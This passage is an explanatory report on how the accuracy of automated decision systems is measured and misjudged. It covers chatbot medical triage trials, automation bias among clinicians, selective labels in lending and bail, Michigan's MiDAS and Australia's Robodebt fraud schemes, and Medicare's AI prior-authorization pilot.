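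The automatic decisions can be wrong more than 5% of the time even when the 95% guarantee holds. A set with both answers always includes the correct one, so all the misses occur where the system returned a single answer. If the system returns a single answer on 40% of claims and the sets miss 5% of the time overall, 5/40 of the single answers, or 12.5%, are wrong. The guarantee also doesn't hold separately for each group of claimants, so the self-employed could have far more misses than everyone else.

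An ensemble is a group of models that assess the same case, and disagreement among them is a warning that the answer may be wrong. But the models may share mistakes, like the separately written programs in the aviation example, especially if they were trained on the same mislabelled records. When they share a mistake, they agree on the wrong answer, so an ensemble offers no general guarantee of flagging errors.

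Liu and colleagues found that a majority vote of three decision models was about one point more accurate than the best model on two kinds of error and less accurate on the other three. Consulting a weaker model only when the best one had low confidence worked better, adding 1.9 to 3.3 points on three kinds of error. It added at most 0.7 points on the other two, where confidence was also least reliable. This method can't correct errors the best model makes with high confidence, because no second model is consulted in those cases.

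Some detectors flag an input as unfamiliar when the network's confidence is low, so they miss inputs far from the training data if the network is confident about them. Hein and colleagues reduced this confidence by training image networks to be unsure about such inputs. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra category, in effect "none of these", and proves that it outweighs the others once an input is far enough away. That would help with the incomes in cents, but the proof offers much less assurance about an input that is only slightly unusual, such as a claim on which the scanner misread one digit.

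Even a good detector raises many false alarms if unfamiliar cases are rare. It also checks only the input. If the law changes and a claim that was invalid last year is now valid, the form looks the same as before, so the detector doesn't flag it and the software refuses the claim with the same confidence score as before.

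## What changes when people use or check the output

Most of the tests described so far ran the software by itself. In deployment, a patient may describe symptoms to a chatbot and decide what to do about the reply, or a doctor or benefits official may approve the output before it takes effect. The outcome then depends on both the software and its user, and together they can be much less accurate than the software alone.

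### A trial with 1,298 members of the public

*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomized trial of this use with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones and pneumonia and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

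Participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them, chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups had to consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

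| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | Better than people using the models (1.76 times the odds) | No significant difference from people using the models |

The 60-point gap in the first column probably exaggerates the loss. A response counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed more had more chances to be right. The level-of-care question avoids this problem because it allowed only one answer, and the gap there was at least 12 points. The comparison with the control group also avoids it, since all participants answered the same questions under the same instructions.

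### Where the correct answers were lost

Out of 100 cases, the models alone would have named a relevant condition in about 95. In conversations with participants, they mentioned one in about 69, and the participants wrote one down in at most 34.

Incomplete descriptions account for much of the first drop. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 opened with only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those the user added more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients.

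The second drop happened because users didn't adopt correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants wrote down, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. A trial co-author wrote in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that participants did not always notice or remember the relevant diagnosis.

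Some of the advice was also wrong or confusing. In two of the 30 conversations, the model began with a correct answer and added incorrect ones when the user gave more details. Two other people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but only the second person had said the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign. The first person's incomplete description may have been part of the problem.

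### Exam questions and simulated patients

To check whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results, Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

GPT-4o also simulated the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, nearly twice as often as the human participants. Their choices were also much more uniform. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten runs chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one.

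Human patients did only slightly better at choosing the level of care in scenarios that were easy for simulated patients, and no better at naming conditions. With only ten scenarios per model, these comparisons are imprecise and could have missed a moderate relationship. The evidence that simulated patients do better than human patients on average is much stronger.

### Whether newer models fix the problem

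The trial ran between August and October 2024, and OpenAI has since retired the model it supplied. A company spokesperson said its current models are significantly better at answering health questions, according to CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*. In the same article, Ethan Goh of Stanford University points out that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health than about a made-up scenario.

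The models already named conditions in 95% of cases when they had the full scenario, so better medical knowledge alone would not have helped much with that task. Newer models would have to be better at getting the facts from users and making the important advice stand out.

In Kopka, Wang and colleagues' *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, using a language model did not improve laypeople's decisions about care, which were right 54.8% of the time before and 54.2% after. A good symptom-checker app raised accuracy from 53.2% to 64.5%. One reason may be that such apps typically ask the user a series of questions, while a chatbot often leaves the user to decide what to mention.

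Tests of 2026 products suggest this weakness persists, though they used written cases instead of human users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Across 960 responses to 60 cases, the tool recommended care that was not urgent enough for 52% of emergencies. Hua and colleagues add that in borderline cases, its advice shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the written case included family or friends playing down the symptoms.

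Hua and colleagues tested three models in July 2026 with four scripts that open vaguely. One begins "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning", and the patient later turns out to have diabetes and to have skipped an insulin dose. In 9 of 12 first replies, the models gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When the researchers added an instruction to ask first, this happened in none of the 12. Even then, only one of the three models immediately asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medication. The test was small, but it suggests that developers can fix part of the problem without a more knowledgeable model.

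### Doctors who receive wrong advice

A trained professional should be better than a patient at rejecting a wrong answer. The main obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. Researchers first described it in aviation.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors were given recommendations that contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

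Doctors given flawed AI recommendations chose the right top diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for other doctors. Their diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9%. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants used the recommendations, although they didn't have to.

These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on those, the doctors with flawed advice got only about 62% of the other three right. Some of that drop may come from losing good advice rather than being misled, because the comparison group had correct recommendations for every case. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't separate the two effects. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that did have a baseline. Correct AI advice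 greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice pushed their accuracy significantly below that baseline.

Experience gives people some protection against wrong automated suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and users would probably soon stop trusting a product that was wrong 30% of the time, so these figures don't predict the error rate in a real clinic.

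### What makes automation bias worse

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes work by Parasuraman and Manzey, who explain automation bias as a problem of how people divide their attention. Checking a system that is nearly always right takes time and seldom finds an error. If one output in 100 is wrong and a proper check takes five minutes, a reviewer spends more than eight hours on checks for each error found. If the vendor improves the system to one error in 1,000, that rises to about 83 hours, or roughly two working weeks. The remaining errors may be harder to catch because they are rarer.

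Time pressure can make errors caused by AI advice worse without making them more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, the advice moved their estimate from the right side of a 25% threshold to the wrong side. The rate was about the same with and without time pressure, but under pressure their estimates were further off.

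That 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was correct, so the pathologists must have accepted a larger share of the wrong suggestions. Only 29 assessments moved from the wrong side to the right side, so the advice did slightly more harm than good on this measure.

People probably trust output more when its language is fluent and confident, but *Augmentation or erosion?* says the studies it reviewed had not tested this directly. Explanations don't reliably help people catch errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when the software showed a visual explanation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* says that people defer more when an output is harder to check, and that junior staff and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often.

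### Obvious errors and persuasive ones

A manager might test reviewers by planting errors at random in the output they check and counting how many they catch. The measured catch rate will be too high if most of the planted errors are obvious and most of the real ones are persuasive.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for both kinds. In the study, 46 doctors answered dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing the answer and sources from a language-model system called CORA. The doctors also judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer.

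In 48 of the 736 decisions, the doctor's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they thought no source supported CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they thought one did.

Suppose a benefits agency's reviewers catch errors at these two rates. The table shows what happens to 500 errors when most are obvious, as in a careless test, and when most are persuasive.

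| | Obvious errors | Persuasive errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted in a test | 450 | 50 | 431 (86%) | 69 |
| In real use | 50 | 450 | 203 (41%) | 297 |

The reviewers are equally careful in both rows, but more than four times as many errors get past them in real use, not counting any high-confidence errors that never reach a reviewer. The mix of errors can shift this way because developers fix obvious errors first and automatic checks remove others.

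The two rates come from small numbers, and the rate for persuasive errors could plausibly be from 17% to 53%. The doctors also judged the sources themselves, and a doctor who was unsure of an answer may have been more likely to see support for a different one. But both rates cover only decisions where the doctor already had the right answer. A reviewer who would have got the case wrong alone is less likely to notice the system's error.

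### The English-test cases

Human review can also fail because the reviewer has no more reliable way to determine the truth than the software does. *We're Not Done Yet*, a guide from the American non-profit research organization MITRE, gives an example from the UK. In 2014, immigration rules required some foreigners to pass an English test that used voice recognition to detect fraud, such as a native speaker taking the oral exam for someone else. Employees checked every flagged recording, but they had too little training, and the government did not understand how often the software was wrong. According to MITRE, the UK cancelled thousands of visas and deported people in error.

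MITRE doesn't report how many of the accused were innocent or how often the employees overruled the software. Its account therefore supports only the point that a person can check every case without providing independent scrutiny. A formula shows what the check has to achieve:

odds of fraud after the check = odds before × (share of cheats the checker confirms / share of innocent people the checker confirms).

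Suppose the software flags 1,000 people, of whom 700 cheated and 300 did not. If a checker can't hear the difference and confirms 90% of flags in both groups, 630 cheats and 270 innocent people remain accused, so 30% of the accused are still innocent. If the checker instead confirms 95% of the flags on cheats and 20% of those on innocent people, 665 cheats and 60 innocent people remain, and the innocent share falls to about 8%.

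An agency can't tell these checkers apart just by how often they agree with the software, because frequent agreement could also mean that nearly all the flags are correct. It can test them by mixing in recordings whose answers it already knows, including some from innocent people, without telling the checkers which recordings the software flagged.

### When people and software do better together

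People often benefit from a system's advice. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial with 68 students. Those with a language model got the top diagnosis right 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one.

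Harm from wrong advice can also be rare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology in which accuracy fell after AI advice in 0.6% of observations, and pathologists adopted a wrong AI answer in 0.2%. Both figures are again shares of all observations, so they may be low mainly because the AI was seldom wrong.

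*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial with real patients, some of whom used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. Their doctors' notes were not detectably different from those of doctors whose patients hadn't used it. This is evidence that the doctors didn't simply copy the chatbot's assessment, but it is also consistent with them ignoring the chatbot.

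Teams of people and software that outperform both the software alone and the unaided person are harder to find. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 50 doctors in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve their reasoning, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors using conventional resources. *AI Consilium* summarizes two later trials in which AI improved doctors' performance, but doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

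The counts that Chanda and colleagues report help to explain this. They imply the following breakdown of the 736 decisions:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right at first | 473 | 48 |
| Doctor wrong at first | 171 | 44 |

CORA alone was right in 644 decisions, or 87.5%, more than the doctors got right with its help. If the doctors had always picked the right answer when either they or CORA had it, they would have reached 94%. They fell short mainly by rejecting good advice. They kept a wrong answer in 61 of the 171 cases where CORA had the right one, and switched from a right answer to CORA's wrong one in 17 of the 48 cases where only they were right.

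If people change their answer only when the system disagrees with them, a team beats the system alone when

a × s > b × (1 − r).

Here a is the number of cases where only the person is right, and b is the number where only the system is right. The person sticks to their answer in a share s of the first group and accepts the system's answer in a share r of the second. In this study the left side is 31 and the right side is 61. To beat CORA with the same a, b and s, the doctors would have had to accept more than about 82% of its good advice, instead of 64%.

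The team's chances improve if people are often right where the system is wrong, which is more likely when they have information the system lacks. The doctors in this study had only a written question, but in a clinic they could examine the patient. Similarly, a benefits official can phone the claimant. CORA's 87.5% may also be inflated, since the questions came from existing benchmarks that its language model could have seen in training.

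People also need to be able to tell good advice from bad. CORA's sources helped overall, because its answers were right more often when the sources seemed to support them, but the sources also made some wrong answers more convincing. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that the benefit may depend on training and on how the advice fits into a doctor's work. Training alone is evidently not enough, since the doctors in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course and still followed planted errors.

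## Decisions whose errors send back no signal

A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may find out when the patient comes back still ill, but a lender that wrongly refuses a borrower usually never finds out, because the borrower gets no loan to repay. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The decision determines which outcomes anyone sees, so accuracy measured after launch covers only some of the cases. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the same decision process people want to improve.

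### What a lender can know about its refusals

A lender's software receives 1,000 applications and approves 700. Of those 700 borrowers, 35 default and 665 repay, so the lender can truthfully report that 95% of its approvals were right. The other 300 applicants get no loan, so the lender doesn't find out how many of them would have repaid.

A refusal is correct if the applicant would have defaulted, but nobody observed whether the 300 refused applicants would have. The software therefore made somewhere between 665 correct decisions out of 1,000 (66.5%), if all 300 would have repaid, and 965 (96.5%), if all 300 would have defaulted. The lender's records fit both figures equally well, and collecting the same kind of records for ten more years would not change that.

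The range is 30 points wide because the lender refused 30% of applicants. A stricter lender therefore knows less about its accuracy, even though its visible record looks better. If it approved only the 200 safest applicants and 2 of them defaulted, it could report 99% accuracy on the loans it made, but its accuracy across all 1,000 applicants could be anything from 19.8% to 99.8%.

Outcomes can also be missing when the decision-maker does not refuse. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that some applicants turn down the terms a lender offers. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes how, after a judge sets a bail amount, the defendant either pays it or stays in jail. Whether a defendant's behaviour on release gets recorded therefore depends partly on whether they could afford to pay.

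### Ways to narrow the range

The mild assumption that refused applicants would have defaulted at least as often as approved ones narrows the range only slightly. It implies that at least 15 of the 300 refusals were correct, which raises the bottom of the range from 66.5% to 68%.

The lender could instead estimate each refused applicant's risk from approved borrowers with similar records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) states two conditions for this to work. Among people with the same recorded data, the decision must be unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of applicant must have some chance of approval.

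The first condition fails if loan officers use information that isn't in the file. Suppose the refused applicants' files resemble those of borrowers who default 10% of the time. If the refused applicants would have defaulted at the same rate, 30 refusals were correct and overall accuracy was 69.5%. But if the officers refused people who had mentioned that they were about to lose their jobs, half of those refused might have defaulted, and accuracy would be 81.5%.

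Full automation removes that problem, because software that decides only from the file has no private information. But if the software refuses everyone below a certain score, the lender has no approved borrowers below that score to learn from. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) raises the same difficulty in criminal justice, where some defendants aren't eligible for bail.

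The most direct remedy is to approve a small random share of the people the software would refuse. If the lender approves 30 of the 300 and 12 default, it can estimate that about 120 of the refusals were correct, which puts overall accuracy at 78.5%. With only 30 loans, this estimate is rough, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 84%. The selection must be truly random, and the lender loses money on the 12 defaults. If a court released high-risk defendants at random, the public would bear the harm from any crimes they committed.

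Where many people make decisions, differences between them can substitute for an experiment. Lakkaraju and colleagues used this idea in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), which introduced a method called contraction. Imagine two judges who each handle 1,000 similar defendants:

1. The lenient judge releases 900, and 180 of them fail to return to court. The strict judge releases 700, and 105 fail to return.
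2. An analyst has the software rank the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by risk and removes the 200 riskiest.
3. The remaining 700 all went free, so the analyst knows what happened to them. If 80 failed to return, the software did better than the strict judge at the same release rate.

This method works even if the judges noticed things that nobody wrote down, but both judges must get comparable cases, as they do when a court assigns cases roughly at random. It can only test rules that are stricter than the most lenient judge. The software also has some unfair advantage in the comparison, because the lenient judge had already detained 100 people, some of whom the software might have released.

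According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), the contraction work showed that algorithms can outperform some judges. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) also relied on near-random assignment of judges. In one of their simulations, the algorithm's policy cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. A real court might not follow the software's ranking, so its results could differ.

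The method stops working on new cases once one program with one threshold has replaced all the judges, because there are no longer stricter and more lenient judges to compare. An agency that plans to automate should probably do this analysis while it still has records of decisions made by different people.

Another approach uses agreement among experts to fill in the missing outcomes. If several loan officers would all refuse an applicant, the analyst assumes that the applicant would have defaulted. This is reasonable if the officers are good judges of risk, but if they share a prejudice, the analyst will count their mistakes as correct decisions.

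### When the decision changes the outcome or the data

Even an observed outcome can mislead if the decision helped to cause it. Suppose software predicts that 15% of a group of borrowers will default, so the lender charges them a high interest rate. Because the payments are hard to keep up, 15% do default, although only 8% would have at the ordinary rate. The prediction looks perfectly calibrated in the lender's records. The opposite can happen in a hospital, where an alarm that gets a patient treated in time may be recorded as false because the patient never became seriously ill.

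Errors also accumulate when a developer retrains a system on the results of its own decisions. Suppose a lender makes 20 trial loans in each of eight occupations and stops lending to any occupation in which four or more borrowers default. If the true default rate is 10% everywhere, each occupation has about a 13% chance of being shut out by bad luck, so the lender should expect to shut out about one of the eight.

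The lender makes no more loans in that occupation, so retraining never corrects the estimate. An occupation that was lucky and had no defaults gets more loans, and its estimated default rate soon rises towards 10%. Further lending therefore corrects estimates that were too optimistic, but those that were too pessimistic can last indefinitely.

Recording a wrong outcome in a fraud system is worse than leaving it blank. If an agency records every uncontested accusation as proven fraud, a model trained on those records will learn to classify people who don't answer letters as fraudulent.

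### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

A lender can't find out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid, but an agency can investigate whether a claimant committed fraud, because the events have already happened. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency nevertheless went almost two years without finding out how often its automated fraud accusations were wrong.

The system, known as MiDAS, opened to claimants in October 2013. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed logic trees, fixed if-then rules that the agency supplied. When an employer's wage report didn't match a claim, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days on paper, the software recorded intentional fraud.

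Replying didn't always help. Certain multiple-choice answers led to a fraud finding even if the claimant also said the mistake was unintentional, and the software could not assess intent. The agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the amount, and could take tax refunds and wages.

Averaging caused some of the false discrepancies. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight. Averaged over the quarter, her wages come to $500 a week, so she seems to have hidden $500 of income in each week she claimed. Averaging gives the right answer for anyone who earns the same amount every week, so a demonstration with steady earners would not have exposed the error.

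The court's account of the preparations mostly covers whether the project was on schedule, within budget and able to do what the agency had asked for. Those checks can't show whether an accused person committed fraud. Advice from a consulting firm, CSG, was only partly helpful. CSG had advised the agency to have the software recommend decisions for an examiner to review, but had also suggested averaging earnings when the employer didn't respond and the claimant gave no credible figures.

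Without a reply from the accused, the agency had no signal that its fraud decision might be wrong. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014, when she had little reason to look there, and a year later recorded fraud because she hadn't replied. It charged her $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. She admitted in testimony that she had deleted some of the agency's emails. Some letters went to old addresses. An attorney told Michigan Public (2015) that many people received demands for money but never received the decision they could have appealed.

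The agency thus treated silence as fraud and then, after the 30-day appeal period, as acceptance of the finding. GovTech's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that records obtained by the Detroit Free Press pointed to another fault, a problem importing data into the $47 million system, so it often accused people without all the information it needed.

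The agency stopped making automated fraud findings in August 2015. A federal lawsuit, state audits and a US Department of Labor review then revealed the extent of the problem. An early state review found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases (93%), according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The fullest count, in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), covers findings that nobody had appealed.

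| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Unappealed cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both | 62,784 | about 70% |

A person whose fraud finding was reversed may still have owed money. The state said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. Some findings were also reversed for lack of proof. In a partial review of the cases with staff involvement, 72% of reversals were due to the use of averaged quarterly wages, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The US Department of Labor had since disallowed averaging, and reviewers reversed those findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers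 were often slow to do. So the 85% measures how often the automated findings lacked adequate support, and the share of people who were paid correctly must be lower.

Judging by the 44%, involving staff seems to have helped, but the cases sent to investigators may have differed from the rest. The court said staff could also use the same logic trees as the software, in which case they would have repeated its mistakes.

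Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies. The state refunded more than $20.8 million after its review. In January 2024, more than ten years after the launch, a court approved a separate $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

### Robodebt in Australia

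The Australian government made a similar mistake on a larger scale between 2015 and 2019, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The scheme divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight while on benefits. People who had worked for only part of the year could appear to have underreported their income. Unless they produced payslips or bank statements, some of them years old, the government could use the average to calculate a debt.

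The government had reason to check both the law and the arithmetic before the full launch. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The department operating the scheme told a 2017 Commonwealth Ombudsman investigation that it had not modelled how many debts were likely to be too high. The Ombudsman nevertheless accepted that the debts were accurate given the information the department had, but they were accurate only in the sense that the software had divided correctly.

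As in Michigan, the people accused had to produce the evidence. Many paid, and a payment looks the same in the accounts whether or not the person owed the money. Some challenged their debts, and from March 2017 members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt. These rulings were a signal of error, but the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the government neither appealed them nor stopped the scheme.

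The scheme collapsed after people took test cases to the Federal Court. In November 2019, the government conceded in Deanna Amato's case that her debt, based on averaged income, was not valid. When he approved a class settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)* (2021), Justice Bernard Murphy wrote that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These figures count debts for which the government had no lawful basis, though some of these people, as with MiDAS, may have owed something.

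### Why few appeals prove little

An agency with few appeals may conclude that it makes few mistakes. But the appeal rate depends on three things:

appeal rate = (share of decisions that are wrong × share of wrong ones appealed) + (share that are right × share of right ones appealed).

Two agencies can have the same appeal rate and very different error rates:

| Out of 1,000 refusals | Agency A | Agency B |
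|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 40 | 600 |
| Appeals against wrong refusals | 20 | 30 |
| Appeals against correct refusals | 10 | 0 |
| Appeal rate | 3% | 3% |
| Error rate | 4% | 60% |

In Agency A, half of the people with a good case appeal, but in Agency B only one in twenty does, perhaps because the letters are confusing or the deadline is short. Even if judges decide every appeal correctly, Agency A's records show only that at least 20 refusals were wrong and at least 10 were right. Like the lender's accuracy, its error rate can be known only within a range, in this case 2% to 99%.

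In Michigan, appeals resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases from the MiDAS period, and another 62,784 were never appealed. Only about 7% of these cases went through an appeal, so an official who assumed that every unappealed finding was correct would have put the error rate at about 7% at most. The review reversed about 44,000 of the unappealed findings, or 65% of the combined total.

The share of appeals that succeed is more useful as a warning than as an estimate of the overall error rate. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports a state audit that found the fraud finding was affirmed in only 8% of appeals. That result should have prompted an immediate check of the unappealed cases. The later review reversed about 70% of those, a smaller share than on appeal.

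The success rate of appeals is usually a poor estimate of the error rate, because people with strong evidence are more likely to appeal and hearings often bring out facts that the agency didn't have. Appeals can also be slow. Michigan's backlog peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), so an agency waiting for rulings would have learned of its errors late.

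An agency gets much better evidence by reinvestigating a random sample of unappealed decisions, large enough to detect the error rate it needs to detect. The reinvestigation has to include contacting the person or the employer. In Michigan's partial review, 15% of the reversals came from new information that staff got by reaching the claimant, which they would have missed by only rereading the file.

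### Medicare's prior-authorization pilot

In January 2026, the US government began a six-year pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors there must either get approval for just over a dozen kinds of treatment under traditional Medicare or face a review before Medicare pays. Six technology companies use AI to help process the requests.

CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, says it wants to reduce the use of services that may be fraudulent, wasteful or of little value to patients. The concern has some basis. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* reports that skin substitutes, which doctors use to cover wounds, made up $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that Medicare spent on the targeted services in 2024, and that average spending per service had risen about 820% in five years. As safeguards, according to the article,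 the pilot leaves Medicare's coverage rules unchanged, exempts emergency care and allows only licensed clinicians to recommend against payment.

Critics reply that busy clinicians may defer to the software. They also object that the government pays the companies a share of the savings from treatments they deny. HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026) reports that officials have promised to penalise companies for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates.

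Patients and doctors in the pilot states have complained of errors, confusion and long waits. In the first three months, officials asked at least four of the six companies for information or plans to correct problems such as slow responses and technical failures, according to government records described in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to obtain the records. Abe Sutton, who heads the office running the pilot, told CBS News in *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* that the pilot aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care.

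The complaints show that the launch went badly for some people, but not how often the decisions are wrong, since satisfied patients have little reason to contact a reporter. *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, cites an estimate that 62% of requests in Texas won approval at the first attempt. That doesn't establish the error rate either, because the other 38% could be requests for wasteful treatments, requests for necessary ones or incomplete forms.

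The best early measurement compares the six states with the rest of the country before and after the pilot's launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that spinal steroid injections were 15.0% lower in the first six months than the comparison implied, and the other targeted services were 19.5% lower. This is good evidence that the pilot reduced treatment. But Medicare saves the same amount whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, and Hannah Neprash, one of the researchers, said they couldn't yet tell which it was.

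Appeals will not capture every patient who goes without treatment. According to The Independent's *Medicare launches pilot program using AI to approve or deny treatment claims*, a denied patient goes without the treatment unless the doctor appeals and wins, but some patients drop out before anyone denies them anything. Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer with back pain, told CBS News that he had spent ten hours on the road over two trips to get one injection. When his clinic asked him to come in again to fill out a form about how he felt, he didn't go. If he never gets his next injection, Medicare's records may show lower spending but no denial or appeal.

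## What each test design can support

Comparing Medicare's pilot states with the rest of the country could show that patients got less treatment, but not whether they needed the treatment they missed. Every test design has a limit of this kind, which depends mainly on who chose the cases, whether anyone acted on the output, and what the testers compared the result with.

The table lists seven designs, roughly from weakest to strongest. Held-out data are cases that a developer sets aside from its own collection and doesn't train on. In silent mode, the system runs on live cases, but decision-makers don't see its output. In a randomized trial, researchers choose at random which patients or claims get the system.

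| Design | Who picks the cases | Failures it can reveal | Failures it can't reveal | Strongest sentence it justifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged demo | The presenter | Few, unless something breaks on stage | How often the system fails | "It has done this at least once." |
| Held-out test data | Chance, within the developer's collection | Memorized training cases | Shortcuts that work throughout the collection | "It gets 92% right on cases from the same source." |
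| External validation | Researchers, from another site's records | Shortcuts, differences between sites | Faulty live data, reactions of staff | "It would have caught 80% of last year's cases at this hospital." |
| Silent mode | Nobody: cases arrive | Faulty live data, too many alarms | What staff would do with the output | "It was right on 85% of our cases this spring." |
| Prospective use with staff | Nobody, within the wards or offices taking part | Ignored alerts, overreliance, delays | Whether people would have fared as well without it | "Our staff got 88% of cases right while using it." |
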